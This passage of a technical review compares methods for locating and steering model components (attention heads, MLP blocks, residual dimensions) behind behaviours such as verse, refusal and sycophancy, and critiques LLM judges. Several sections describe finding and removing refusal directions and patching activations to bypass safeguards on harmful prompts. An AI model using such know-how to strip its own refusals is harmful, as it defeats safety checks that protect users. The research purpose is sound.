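Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose attention heads because only heads move information between positions. That justifies including heads in the search, but not leaving out MLP blocks. For example, a head may bring the instruction "verse" to the eightieth token, where an MLP block turns it into a line break.

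### Harmful output and late MLP blocks

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, trace harmful output mainly to MLP blocks in late layers and find that most attention blocks have almost no effect. They studied six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came in pairs such as "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" and the same request for a book. They ran the harmful prompt, inserted activations from the harmless one, and measured the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

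IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

Here |P − Q| is the sum of the absolute differences between two predictions over the whole vocabulary. A positive result means patching component M brought the prediction closer to the one for the harmless prompt.

The effect of late MLP blocks was about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B, where it is hard to distinguish from zero. The distance between two predictions can be as large as 2, so an effect of 0.15 corresponds to moving a net 7.5 percentage points of probability.

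These results don't contradict GCM, because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues never scored MLP blocks and Ganguli and Moraffah never scored single heads. GCM also scores whole responses, while Ganguli and Moraffah measure only the next token. Measuring only the next token favours late layers, where a patch at the prompt has little effect beyond the first response token.

Heads and MLP blocks could also perform successive steps of one process, as they seem to when GPT-J adds two numbers. Heads might carry the information that a request is harmful to the end of the prompt, where late MLP blocks use it to produce the opening of a refusal. Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors for refusal work mainly through attention, which fits this account.

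The case for MLP blocks as the source of harmful output is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb but explains how to make a book, shifting its prediction for the bomb prompt towards its prediction for the book prompt moves it from refusal to an answer. A high score may therefore indicate a component that carries refusal or one that carries the topic. In a case study of these two prompts, the most likely token changed from "calor" to "shelter" after some patches. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret such changes as a bypass of the model's safeguards, but neither word indicates refusal or compliance.

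Their results for whole layers are also hard to reconcile with the method they describe. Replacing every activation after the final layer should reproduce the harmless prediction and give the highest possible score, provided the prompts line up, but they report negative scores there in all six models. This could be because the prompts don't line up, or because activations were inserted into a different layer from the one they came from.

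They also conclude that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, because patching small blocks of neurons had no significant effect while patching larger components did. An effect spread thinly over many neurons would produce the same pattern. Steering the three layers with the largest effects improved the models' defence against harmful prompts by only about 4%.

An engineer can answer the question for the behaviour she is studying by scoring MLP blocks with GCM's outcome. With 40 blocks and 100 recorded responses, this takes 4,000 patched runs, a fortieth of the number needed for all the heads. If she uses gradients, the backward passes she already runs for the heads also provide estimates for the MLP blocks.

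### Training gates on all heads at once

Nam et al. score heads without prompt pairs. In causal head gating, they multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and train all the gates together while the model's weights stay frozen. The loss they minimise is

loss(G) = − Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G_head)

The first sum, over prompts x and their target texts y, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Minimizing it opens the gates of heads that help predict the target and closes the gates of heads that hinder prediction. The second sum is over the heads. The function σ⁻¹ turns a gate value into log-odds, which Nam et al. clip to keep this term small. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ towards 0.

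The second term is needed because a head with no influence on the text gets no signal from the first, so its gate could end up anywhere. Nam et al. first train with λ = 0, then continue from that point twice, once with a positive λ (giving G⁺) and once with a negative λ (giving G⁻). A head's role depends on how its gate responds, as in these invented values:

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for this role |
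| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitating: the gate stays open under pressure to close | 0.98 | 0.95 | G⁻ = 0.95 |
| Interfering: the gate stays closed under pressure to open | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 − G⁺ = 0.95 |
| Irrelevant: the gate follows the pressure | 0.97 | 0.04 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) = 0.93 |

One passage of the paper gives the irrelevance score as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺). That formula would give the irrelevant head in the table a score of only about 0.001, so implementations should use the version shown here.

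Nam et al. tested the scores on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. Closing the gates of facilitating heads made the target text less likely, and closing the gates of interfering heads made it more likely. Closing the gates of irrelevant heads had little effect.

They also compared the gates with causal mediation in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by repeating the mediation analyses from two earlier papers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looks for heads that carry the task shown by a set of examples, such as giving antonyms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for heads that handle abstract patterns such as ABA. In both analyses, the mediating heads had much higher facilitation scores than the other heads (t = 8.52 and t = 11.18).

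That comparison used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 training runs because the gates vary from run to run. In the main experiments, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs. At most 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten runs on syntax, compared with 18–38% on mathematics. A single run finds one set of heads that works, so experimenters should train the gates several times before calling any head important.

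The method suits long responses because y can be any text, including a worked solution or a whole poem. Nothing has to line up token for token, and the experimenter doesn't have to find a prose counterpart to each prompt. Fitting the gates takes minutes because there is only one number to train per head.

But closing a gate is a gradual knockout. Training on poems would identify heads that the model needs to write verse when asked, and many of these would be heads it needs to write anything at all. To isolate part of a task, Nam et al. train the gates to preserve performance on one dataset and destroy it on another:

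contrastive loss = loss on the data to retain − loss on the data to forget

They used this to separate following a written instruction from inferring a task from examples. They trained on five word tasks and tested on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates meant to disable instruction following reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only to 92% with examples. Gates meant to disable inferring the task from examples were less selective, and also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

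An experimenter could train gates in the same way to retain prose and forget verse. The gates should then stay open on heads that both depend on, such as those for grammar. The experimenter would need to add the λ term separately, because it is identical in the two losses and cancels in the formula as printed. The result would still be a list of heads that verse depends on, and some of them may not be able to turn a prose answer into verse.

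### Learning a mask together with the steering vector

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, learn where to steer and how to steer at the same time. They work on the residual stream after one layer, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B. Their method, CAS-BiPO, changes the activation h to

h + α (m ⊙ v)

where v is a steering vector of length 1, α is the steering strength, and the mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. After training, they round the mask so that each dimension is either on or off.

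The training data are questions with a preferred and a dispreferred response. Let Δ⁺ be the change in the log probability of the preferred response when the model is steered, and Δ⁻ the change for the dispreferred one. The loss is

− log σ( s β (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) ) + s λ ‖m‖₁

where σ is the sigmoid function, β sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries. At each step, s is randomly 1 or −1 and the steering vector takes the same sign, so that adding the vector strengthens the behaviour and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

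The difference Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is GCM's outcome with the unpatched value subtracted. GCM measures how a stored activation changes this outcome, whereas CAS-BiPO searches for the edit that changes it most.

Doan and colleagues trained on 320 to 700 examples per task, and each run took about two GPU hours. A judge model rated new responses from 1 to 4 for three behaviours. On power-seeking, the masked vectors scored 2.86–2.87 and a vector trained on all dimensions scored 2.94. The corresponding scores were 3.73–3.77 and 3.84 for hallucination, and 3.96 and 3.98 for wealth-seeking. In the fourth task, defence against harmful requests, about 2% of attacks succeeded with a mask and none succeeded without one.

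CAS-BiPO's masked vector reportedly keeps 97–100% of the full vector's effectiveness with 10–30% of the dimensions. Both figures look too favourable. The first is the masked vector's rating divided by the full vector's, without subtracting the rating that unsteered responses receive. If unsteered responses averaged 2.0 on power-seeking, the masked vector would have produced about 91% of the full vector's shift.

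The second figure is the target, which training didn't reach. When Doan and colleagues aimed to switch off 70%, 80% or 90% of the dimensions, the power-seeking masks switched off 66–68%. The loss may explain this. Because s is equally often 1 and −1, the penalty pushes towards smaller masks half the time and larger ones the other half.

### Mediators or a sufficient set

Doan and colleagues define the mediating dimensions as the smallest set that, when steered alone, affects behaviour as much as steering every dimension. They list as an assumption that their learned mask finds this set. Their results support the claim that steering the dimensions in the mask is sufficient to change the behaviour, but other sets may do just as well.

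Their main evidence for mediation is how steering layer 15 changes the activations after layer 16. A mask covering 26.7% of the dimensions contained 94.3% of the total change. But layer 16 adds its output to the residual stream it receives, so anything added to a dimension after layer 15 is still there after layer 16. Most of the change would fall within the mask even if those dimensions had nothing to do with power-seeking. The control is also puzzling, because a random set of the same size contained 51.2% of the change, when it should contain about 26.7% on average.

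Good steering with a third of the dimensions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a vector's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest third by magnitude account for about 82% of its squared length. Setting the rest to zero leaves a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. A better control would take the vector trained on all dimensions, keep only as many of its largest entries as the mask keeps, and steer with the result.

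A dimension can be useful for steering without being a mediator. *Causal Abstraction* describes an activation that has the same value for every input. Patching it from another prompt changes nothing, so its indirect effect is zero, but setting it to an unusual value may still change the response.

An experimenter can test a learned mask in three ways:

- She can patch the masked dimensions with their values from a contrasting prompt, without adding a steering vector. If the recorded response doesn't become more likely, the mask is a way of controlling the behaviour but probably doesn't carry it in normal use.
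- She can train a second mask that may not use any dimension from the first. If it steers equally well, the first set was sufficient but not unique.
- She can repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the masks, as Nam et al. did with their gates.

A sufficient set of components may be all an engineer needs if she only wants to control the model. It may not be enough if she wants to explain the behaviour or remove it by disabling those components.

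### Selecting a direction without reading the response

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, choose a steering direction for refusal by comparing activations, without looking for refusal words or judging any responses. They begin with the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the last five prompt positions in every layer, which gives 200 candidates in a model with 40 layers. They then find the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, and test each candidate there:

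1. Add the direction while the model processes harmless prompts, and compute how similar the activations become to those on harmful prompts.
2. Remove the direction while it processes harmful prompts, and compute how similar the activations become to those on harmless prompts.
3. Add the two cosine similarities and select the candidate with the highest total.

Siu and colleagues still use output probabilities to a small extent, to exclude candidate directions that change the model's predictions too much on harmless prompts. In eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the selected directions generally steered about as well as those chosen by looking for refusal tokens.

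The selection could also be tried on verse, since it needs no characteristic phrase. But it compares activations only at the point where the response begins, so it could miss whatever keeps a poem in verse after that. It also scores a direction by how closely it makes the model's internal state resemble another state, and only a test on new responses can show whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

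The methods differ in what they require and in what a successful selection shows. The pass counts assume a model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer.

| Method and unit | Data needed | Cost | What the selection proves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCM: attention heads | Aligned prompt pairs with two recorded responses | For 50 pairs, 160,000 passes by patching or the equivalent of 350 by gradients | Patching a head changes the relative probability of the recorded responses; gradients only estimate this |
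| Ganguli and Moraffah: layers, blocks and groups of neurons | Aligned prompt pairs | One patched pass per unit and pair | Patching the unit changes the next-token prediction |
| Causal head gating: attention heads | Prompts with target texts | Minutes per run, with several runs needed | The heads left on are enough to produce the target text |
| CAS-BiPO: dimensions in one layer | Questions with a preferred and a dispreferred response | About two GPU hours per run | Steering the selected dimensions is enough to change the behaviour |
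| COSMIC: one direction | Harmful and harmless prompts | Up to 40,000 short passes with 200 validation prompts | Adding or removing the direction makes the activations resemble those on the other kind of prompt |

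## Steering the chosen heads and judging the new responses

After using the ranking to choose which heads to change, the experimenter has to decide what activations to give them. During scoring, she could take each head's activation from the verse version of the same question. When steering, she has only the user's prompt, so she needs an edit that works for questions she has never seen. She also has to judge the new responses herself or with a model, because nobody recorded them in advance.

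### Three ways to change a head

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compare three steering methods. Let z be a head's output on the new prompt, c̄ its average output over the contrasting prompts, ō its average over the original prompts, and α the steering strength. The methods replace z with:

- mean steering: α c̄
- difference-in-means steering: z + α (c̄ − ō)
- representation fine-tuning (ReFT): z + Rᵀ(Wz + b − Rz)

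The paper's formulas leave out α, which appears only in the text. In the appendix, the second formula is also missing "z +", although the sentence above it describes an addition. Code that followed that formula would replace the head's output with the difference.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and only the first is related to verse. The head's average output is (1.5, 2.0) on verse prompts and (0.5, 2.0) on prose prompts, and its output on a new question is (1.0, 3.0). With α = 2, difference-in-means steering adds twice the difference between the averages, which gives (3.0, 3.0) and leaves the second number unchanged. Mean steering replaces the output with twice the verse average, (3.0, 4.0), which discards what the head computed for this question and changes the second number as well as the first.

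ReFT learns an edit that replaces a head's output z with z + Rᵀ(Wz + b − Rz), where R is a matrix with a few orthonormal rows. The edit changes the components of z along those rows from Rz to Wz + b and leaves the part of z orthogonal to them unchanged. Training adjusts R, W and b until the model answers the prose prompt with the recorded poem.

Only ReFT needs target responses to train on, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call it supervised and the other two methods unsupervised. But the other two still require someone to sort the prompts into verse and prose, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, classifies difference-in-means as supervised. ReFT is also a weaker test of a ranking of heads, because training can adapt the edit to whichever heads are chosen.

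Scaling every steering vector to the same length helped ReFT but hurt the other two methods. It probably hurt difference-in-means because a vector's length reflects how much the prompts affect the head. If they hardly affect it, c̄ − ō is short and mostly noise, and rescaling makes it as long as the vector of a head that matters.

### How many heads, and how strongly

The experimenter has to choose the steering strength α and the share k of top-ranked heads to steer. In a model with 1,600 heads, a k of 5% means 80 heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried 12 values of k (each whole percentage from 1 to 10, plus 50 and 100) with ten strengths from 1 to 10. Across three models, three tasks, three steering methods and five ways of choosing heads, this makes 16,200 combinations.

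As either setting grows, success tends to rise, level off and then fall. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this for α with a simplified model that predicts one token. Give each token a number M, its average log probability in contexts that show the target concept minus its average in contexts that don't. Steering with the difference in means then multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM), and the model rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With three invented tokens, the result is:

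| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "is" | 0 | 90% | 51% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| "drifts" | 2 | 9% | 38% | 50% | 6% |
| "river" | 3 | 1% | 11% | 41% | 94% |

As α increases, a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the model's current prediction, and that average also rises. The probability of "drifts" therefore peaks just below α = 2 and then declines, even though the word suits a poem, while the probability of "river" keeps growing. The model can still choose among poetic words at α = 2 but has almost no choice at α = 5. If this happened at every position, it would write "river" over and over.

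Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for individual tokens in eleven real models. The share of responses that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, which climbs and then levels off. The steered model's loss on ordinary text grows with the square of α when α is small, so even weak steering does some damage. A response succeeds only if it shows the concept and is readable, so the success rate falls once the share showing the concept has levelled off and the damage continues.

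At very high steering strengths, the response stops depending on the question, because a transformer rescales the residual stream before it predicts a token and a large enough steering vector makes the rest of the stream negligible. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a vector added to the residual stream after one layer. GCM changes heads in many layers, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but those layers also rescale their inputs, so the effect is probably similar.

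The share of heads also has an optimum. The first heads on the list produce most of the effect, while heads further down add less verse but still disrupt the model. In the GCM experiments, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects, fell as either k or α increased.

Scoring changes a head's activation much less than the best steering settings do. Patching a head moves its activation from the prose value to the verse value, a step about as large as α = 1. The best difference-in-means settings in the paper use strengths of 6 to 10, and nobody has measured the heads' individual effects at those strengths. An experimenter who plans to steer at α = 8 could re-score the top 200 heads by adding 8(c̄ − ō) to each head's activation instead of patching it, which takes 20,000 runs for 100 recorded responses.

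### Choosing the settings on separate data

To pick the best setting for each model and task, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues first found the steering strength with the highest success rate at each k. They then chose the k below 10% with the highest rate, taking the smaller k if there was a tie. They used the same 50 prompts to pick the setting, rank the heads and compute the vectors.

Luck alone can make the best-scoring combination look better than it is. If all 90 combinations of nine shares and ten strengths had a true success rate of 80%, and their results on 50 prompts were independent, the best would score about 93% on average. Neighbouring settings produce similar responses, so the real inflation is smaller, but measuring it requires new prompts. The paper avoids this problem when comparing ways of choosing heads by averaging over all 120 settings. Its tests on other datasets also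 use new prompts.

Of the nine best difference-in-means settings, three use the highest strength tested and four use the highest share allowed, so better settings may lie beyond these limits.

A safer procedure divides the pairs into three sets. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure on a model that reads images and text. Each image is a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the model has to name the letter inside a given shape, such as the star.

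1. They patched all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs and ranked them by effect.
2. They patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on 100 other pairs, and used the results to choose the number of heads.
3. They reported results on 500 further pairs, with the same number of random heads from the same layers as a control.

The study selected 16 heads for one step of the task. Patching them changed the answer as predicted in 85.9% of test cases, compared with at most 0.1% for the random heads. Drawing the random heads from the same layers matters because heads in the middle of a network may affect the output more than others, regardless of what information they carry. The study patched heads to change a single letter, so there was no steering strength to tune and no need for a judge to assess the responses, but the same division of the data works equally well for verse.

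The steering vectors should come from the first set, as the ranking does. The random heads should get their own search over k and α on the second set, because using only settings tuned for the ranked heads would put the control at a disadvantage. With 50 handwritten refusal pairs, the experimenter can rotate the sets. She ranks on 30 pairs, tunes on 10 and tests on 10, then repeats this four times with different test pairs. This way she tests on every pair once and sees how much the selected heads change between rounds.

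Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a way to shorten the search for a steering strength. The experimenter first finds the strength at which the model breaks down, for example by making nearly the same prediction for different questions. She can check this from the model's probabilities without a judge. She then searches only below that strength and picks the value that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss on ordinary text within a limit set in advance.

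Comparing the chosen heads with random ones tests the ranking, but a user of the method would also want to know whether it works better than a plain instruction. In Wu and colleagues' test of 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, prompting scored an average of 0.89 out of 2, LoRA (a low-compute form of fine-tuning) 0.62, and difference-in-means 0.24. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, scored 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA by using a supervised procedure to select and label the features. A steering method may therefore score poorly because of a poor choice of what to steer.

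### What counts as a success

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rates each steered response in three separate runs. In one run, it rates the concept from 1 to 5, using the task-specific statements used to check the recorded pairs. In the other two, it rates relevance and fluency from 0 to 2, using prompts taken from AxBench. A response counts as a success only if it gets the top score on all three.

This is stricter than the rule in AxBench, where all three scores run from 0 to 2 and the overall score is their harmonic mean. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 in AxBench but counts as a failure in GCM. A zero on any question gives zero under both rules. The strict rule is easy to interpret, but it can't distinguish a near miss from gibberish, so storing the three scores separately is worthwhile.

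The judge gives lower refusal rates than a search for marker phrases, but this doesn't show that the phrase search overcounts refusals, because the judge also requires responses to be relevant and fluent. The judge's advantage is that it excludes responses that aren't fluent, such as "I cannot" repeated forty times, which the phrase search would count as refusals.

The relevance question may cause the opposite error. The judge has to point out references to the instruction, and "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" contains none. This is a valid refusal, but it would probably lose a point for relevance and count as a failure. An experimenter who wants to compare the two measures should therefore use the concept score alone with the phrase search.

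### How well the judge matches a person

To check the judge, a single annotator labelled about 200 examples for each of the five questions, half of them positive and half negative. The paper reports accuracy (the share of examples on which the annotator and the judge agreed), Cohen's κ and the F1 score. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

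The last two columns of the table are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its accuracy and F1 figures if the 100 positives are responses that the judge accepted. This is likely, because the responses were sampled before they were annotated.

| Question | Accuracy | κ | Judge accepts, annotator rejects | Judge rejects, annotator accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 0.89 | 0.79 | at most 2 | about 20 |
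| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.65 | about 7 | about 28 |
| Refusal | 0.84 | 0.68 | 27 | 5 |
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.65 | about 28 | about 7 |
| Verse | 0.95 | 0.91 | about 7 | about 2 |

The judge recognises verse well, but it is more lenient than the annotator on refusal and sycophancy, where the annotator rejected more than a quarter of the responses the judge accepted. If the judge found the concept in 80% of steered responses to the refusal prompts, the annotator would have found it in about 59% (0.80 × 0.73 + 0.20 × 0.05). This estimate assumes that the calibration sample resembles those steered responses, and the judge's acceptances are probably more reliable at a setting where steering works well. The judge is stricter than the annotator on relevance and fluency, which offsets some of the error.

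*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. It criticises the common practice of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth.

Kappa (κ) adds no information beyond accuracy in this sample because half the judge's labels are positive, which makes chance agreement always 50% and κ twice the accuracy minus one. Kappa matters more when one label is rare. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) checks a GPT-4o judge of mistaken refusals on 250 random responses and finds 99.2% agreement with human labels. If only 4% of such responses were mistaken refusals, a judge that never reported one would still agree with the human labels 96% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tests 21 judge models and finds κ 33 to 41 percentage points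 below raw agreement on one standard benchmark.

With only one annotator, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors. An accuracy of 0.82 on fluency would be as good as a second person's if two people agreed 82% of the time, but poor if they agreed 98% of the time. The confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of examples, as the paper acknowledges. Having a second annotator label 100 of the examples would resolve most of the uncertainty about the judge.

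The calibration also treats each question separately, but success depends on all three. The experimenter can calibrate the final verdict directly by having people label responses as successes or failures. The responses should come from the settings she intends to report, because a judge that does well on normal text may do worse on text from a strongly steered model.

### Questions that let failures through

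The comparative questions for refusal and sycophancy are as easy to satisfy after steering as for the recorded pairs. Requiring the top rating of 5 doesn't help, because the rating measures how sure the judge is rather than how much the hesitation grew. If steering adds "I'm not sure I'm the right one to ask" to an otherwise complete speech, the judge can strongly agree that the response is more hesitant.

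Here too, it is safer to ask about each response separately and count a success only when the answer changes from no to yes. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses a judge from a different model family, which sees one response at a time and assigns it to one of four options. The procedure picks the option letter with the highest probability, without having the judge generate any text. The probabilities also show when the choice was close.

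GCM's comparisons always put the steered response first, so a judge that favours the first position would inflate every success rate. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that gave almost the same answers when comparisons were repeated (reliability above 0.95) but still had a strong position bias. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count only the responses that pass both times.

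Fluent fragments are harder to catch. The fluency prompt calls the response a "sentence fragment" and tells the judge to ignore whether it is complete. Under the relevance prompt, the judge considers only the topic, regardless of coherence. No question covers whether the response makes sense as a whole or answers what the user asked. The paper's steered poem about sorrow opens with "hides in shadows", a verb without a subject, which a judge may accept as poetic licence. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which judge models often missed deliberate damage to the coherence of long texts.

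A steered response can also stay fluent and on topic while its facts get worse, so the experimenter needs a test of knowledge in addition to the judge. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues treat good fluency and relevance scores as a sign that steering leaves the model's abilities intact, but in their MMLU tests, the GCM variants that found the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to cause the largest drops in performance.

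Better wording of the judge's prompt is probably the easiest improvement. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the evaluation criteria are critical to a judge's reliability, and that having it reason before answering helps little once the criteria are clear. A clear criterion for refusal would be "The response declines to provide what the user asked for". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that small changes to the input can produce completely different evaluations, so the experimenter should try two or three wordings and check whether the results hold.

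A second judge from another model family provides a further check on the scores. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering studies usually rely on one judge, sometimes from the same family as the model that supplied the data, and that the reliability of such judges for evaluating steering is poorly understood. GCM uses a Llama judge for Qwen, OLMo and SOLAR models, which avoids the most obvious overlap between judge and steered model.

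### Reading probabilities as well as text

A judge sees only the text that the model wrote. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) argues that an evaluation should also consider the probabilities from which that text was sampled. In one example, a Llama 2 model was steered towards short-sighted choices and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The steering seemed to have failed because the model chose "the latter", but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have given the opposite answer.

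They also ask for tests on open-ended responses and comparisons across behaviours and with the unsteered model. A vector meant to make the same model accept changes to its programming worked on a multiple-choice question but failed when they removed the choices. GCM judges whole responses, which meets the request for open-ended tests.

Their own measure compares the log probabilities of recorded texts with and without steering. It uses 50 prompts, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that opposes it. The vector for short-sightedness made both the far-sighted and the short-sighted texts less likely. This would have counted as progress if they had measured only the difference between the two log probabilities.

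An experimenter who has built a GCM dataset can run the same test with little extra work by steering the model on the test prompts, feeding in the recorded poem and prose, and checking whether the poem has become more likely. If the judge classifies more responses as verse but the recorded poems have become less likely, the steered model may be writing a different kind of verse, or the judge may be counting damaged prose with line breaks as verse. Reading twenty of the responses will usually show which explanation is right.

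## Test results against probes, random heads and steering every head

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested GCM on three chat models: SOLAR (10.7 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (13 billion) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). For each combination of model, task and steering method, they compared five ways of selecting heads: the three GCM variants, linear probes and random selection. They tested each selection with 120 pairs of k (the share of heads steered) and α (the steering strength), for a total of 16,200 settings. Each setting produced 50 steered responses, and its success rate is the share that met all three of the judge's criteria. The experiment produced 810,000 responses, but from only 150 different prompts, 50 per task.

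All the figures below come from the February 2026 version. In its abstract, the researchers wrote that GCM "consistently outperforms" the probes. In the April 2026 revision, they removed "consistently" from that claim and "Surgical" from the title. The February results support the more cautious wording.

### The two baselines

The probes come from inference-time intervention (Li et al., 2023), a steering method that selects heads by how well a linear classifier can read the behaviour from their activations. Applied to GCM's recorded pairs, the procedure has four steps:

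1. Join each prompt to its recorded response and run the model on the whole text.
2. Store the output of every head at the last token.
3. For each head, train a classifier on four fifths of the texts to tell those that show the behaviour from those that don't.
4. Rank the heads by the classifier's accuracy on the remaining fifth.

This is a weak baseline for such a small dataset. Fifty pairs give 100 texts, with 80 used for training and about 20 for measuring each head's accuracy. A head's output in these models has 128 numbers, more than the number of training texts, so a linear classifier can fit the training texts perfectly for almost any head. Telling a finished poem from a paragraph of prose is also easy, so the classifiers for many heads probably label all 20 test texts correctly. If 200 heads tie for first place, accuracy can't be used to choose the 16 that make up the top 1%.

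The probes also use the last token of the response, while the steering vectors act on the prompt. A head that detects line breaks in a finished poem would get a high probe score even if it has no effect on whether the model writes verse. GCM's scores probably come from patches to the prompt, so when GCM beats the probes, the reason could be that it measures causal influence or only that it uses the right position. Training the probes on the last token of the prompt would separate these explanations.

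The random baseline picks heads with equal probability from the whole model. These heads also get proper steering vectors, so the baseline shows how much of the success comes from steering any heads toward the contrasting prompt.

Ranking the heads by how far their average activations differ between the two kinds of prompt would have provided a third baseline with almost no extra work. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) makes a similar comparison for much smaller units than heads, in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Its own method, which ranks units by how consistently they affect the output across contrasting pairs, scored 83.96. Ranking by activation difference scored 83.12 and random selection 79.08, so the simpler ranking achieved 83% of the method's improvement over random selection. The same might hold for attention heads, in which case the causal scores would add little.

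### Average success

Over all models, tasks, steering methods and settings, activation patching and attribution patching each averaged 40%. Probes averaged 34%, random heads 27% and knockouts 26%. The gradient estimate therefore did as well as patching every head. The averages conceal large differences between the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, as this selection shows:

| Model, task and steering method | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random heads |
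| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOLAR, verse, difference in means | 46% | 46% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| OLMo, verse, difference in means | 34% | 36% | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| SOLAR, refusal, difference in means | 24% | 23% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, difference in means | 79% | 78% | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| OLMo, sycophancy, mean steering | 67% | 70% | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, mean steering | 46% | 44% | 11% | 61% | 39% |
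| SOLAR, verse, mean steering | 13% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 5% |
| OLMo, verse, ReFT | 33% | 45% | 39% | 25% | 43% |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, ReFT | 58% | 57% | 56% | 58% | 57% |

Verse with difference-in-means steering is GCM's best case. Steering the heads chosen by patching succeeded about three times as often as steering those chosen by probes or at random, in two models. Verse is also the task that most needs a score based on the whole response.

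The sycophancy results are much less informative about the selection. Random heads in SOLAR succeeded 60% of the time with difference-in-means steering, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that steering a random 3% of heads can reach 100% on this task. When almost any heads work, a good ranking can't improve much on a random choice.

With mean steering, the probes sometimes beat GCM by a wide margin. On verse in Qwen they averaged 45% against GCM's 20%, and SOLAR shows the same pattern on both verse and sycophancy. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that mean steering replaces whatever a head computed for the question with a scaled average. Patching tends to select heads that strongly influence the text, so overwriting them may do more harm than overwriting heads that matter less.

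### The choice of heads and the steering method

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ran a separate significance test for each of the 27 combinations. Each steering method accounts for nine of them, three models times three tasks. The following counts come from those tests and show in how many of the nine a GCM variant did significantly better than a baseline:

| Steering method | Activation patching beats probes | Activation patching beats random heads | Knockouts beat probes | Knockouts beat random heads |
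| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 8 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean steering | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| ReFT | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Activation patching beat random heads in every combination without ReFT. It did well against the probes only with difference-in-means steering. The exception with that method was refusal in OLMo, where the probes beat all three GCM variants.

ReFT gained least from head selection, probably because its training adapts the edit to whichever heads it is given. On verse in OLMo, ReFT reached its best result, 100%, with 1% of the heads, selected using knockouts. An engineer who has target responses and is willing to train on them can probably spend less effort ranking heads.

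With difference-in-means steering, knockouts beat random heads in all nine combinations, even though their overall average is no better than chance (26% against 27%). That poor average comes mostly from the other two steering methods. This makes sense for mean steering, because knockouts pick heads that the model needs and mean steering overwrites them. The nine wins weaken the explanation that knockouts mostly pick heads that difference-in-means steering can't move. But knockouts did clearly worse than patching in the cells above, and this explanation may still account for part of that gap.

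### How much the small p-values mean

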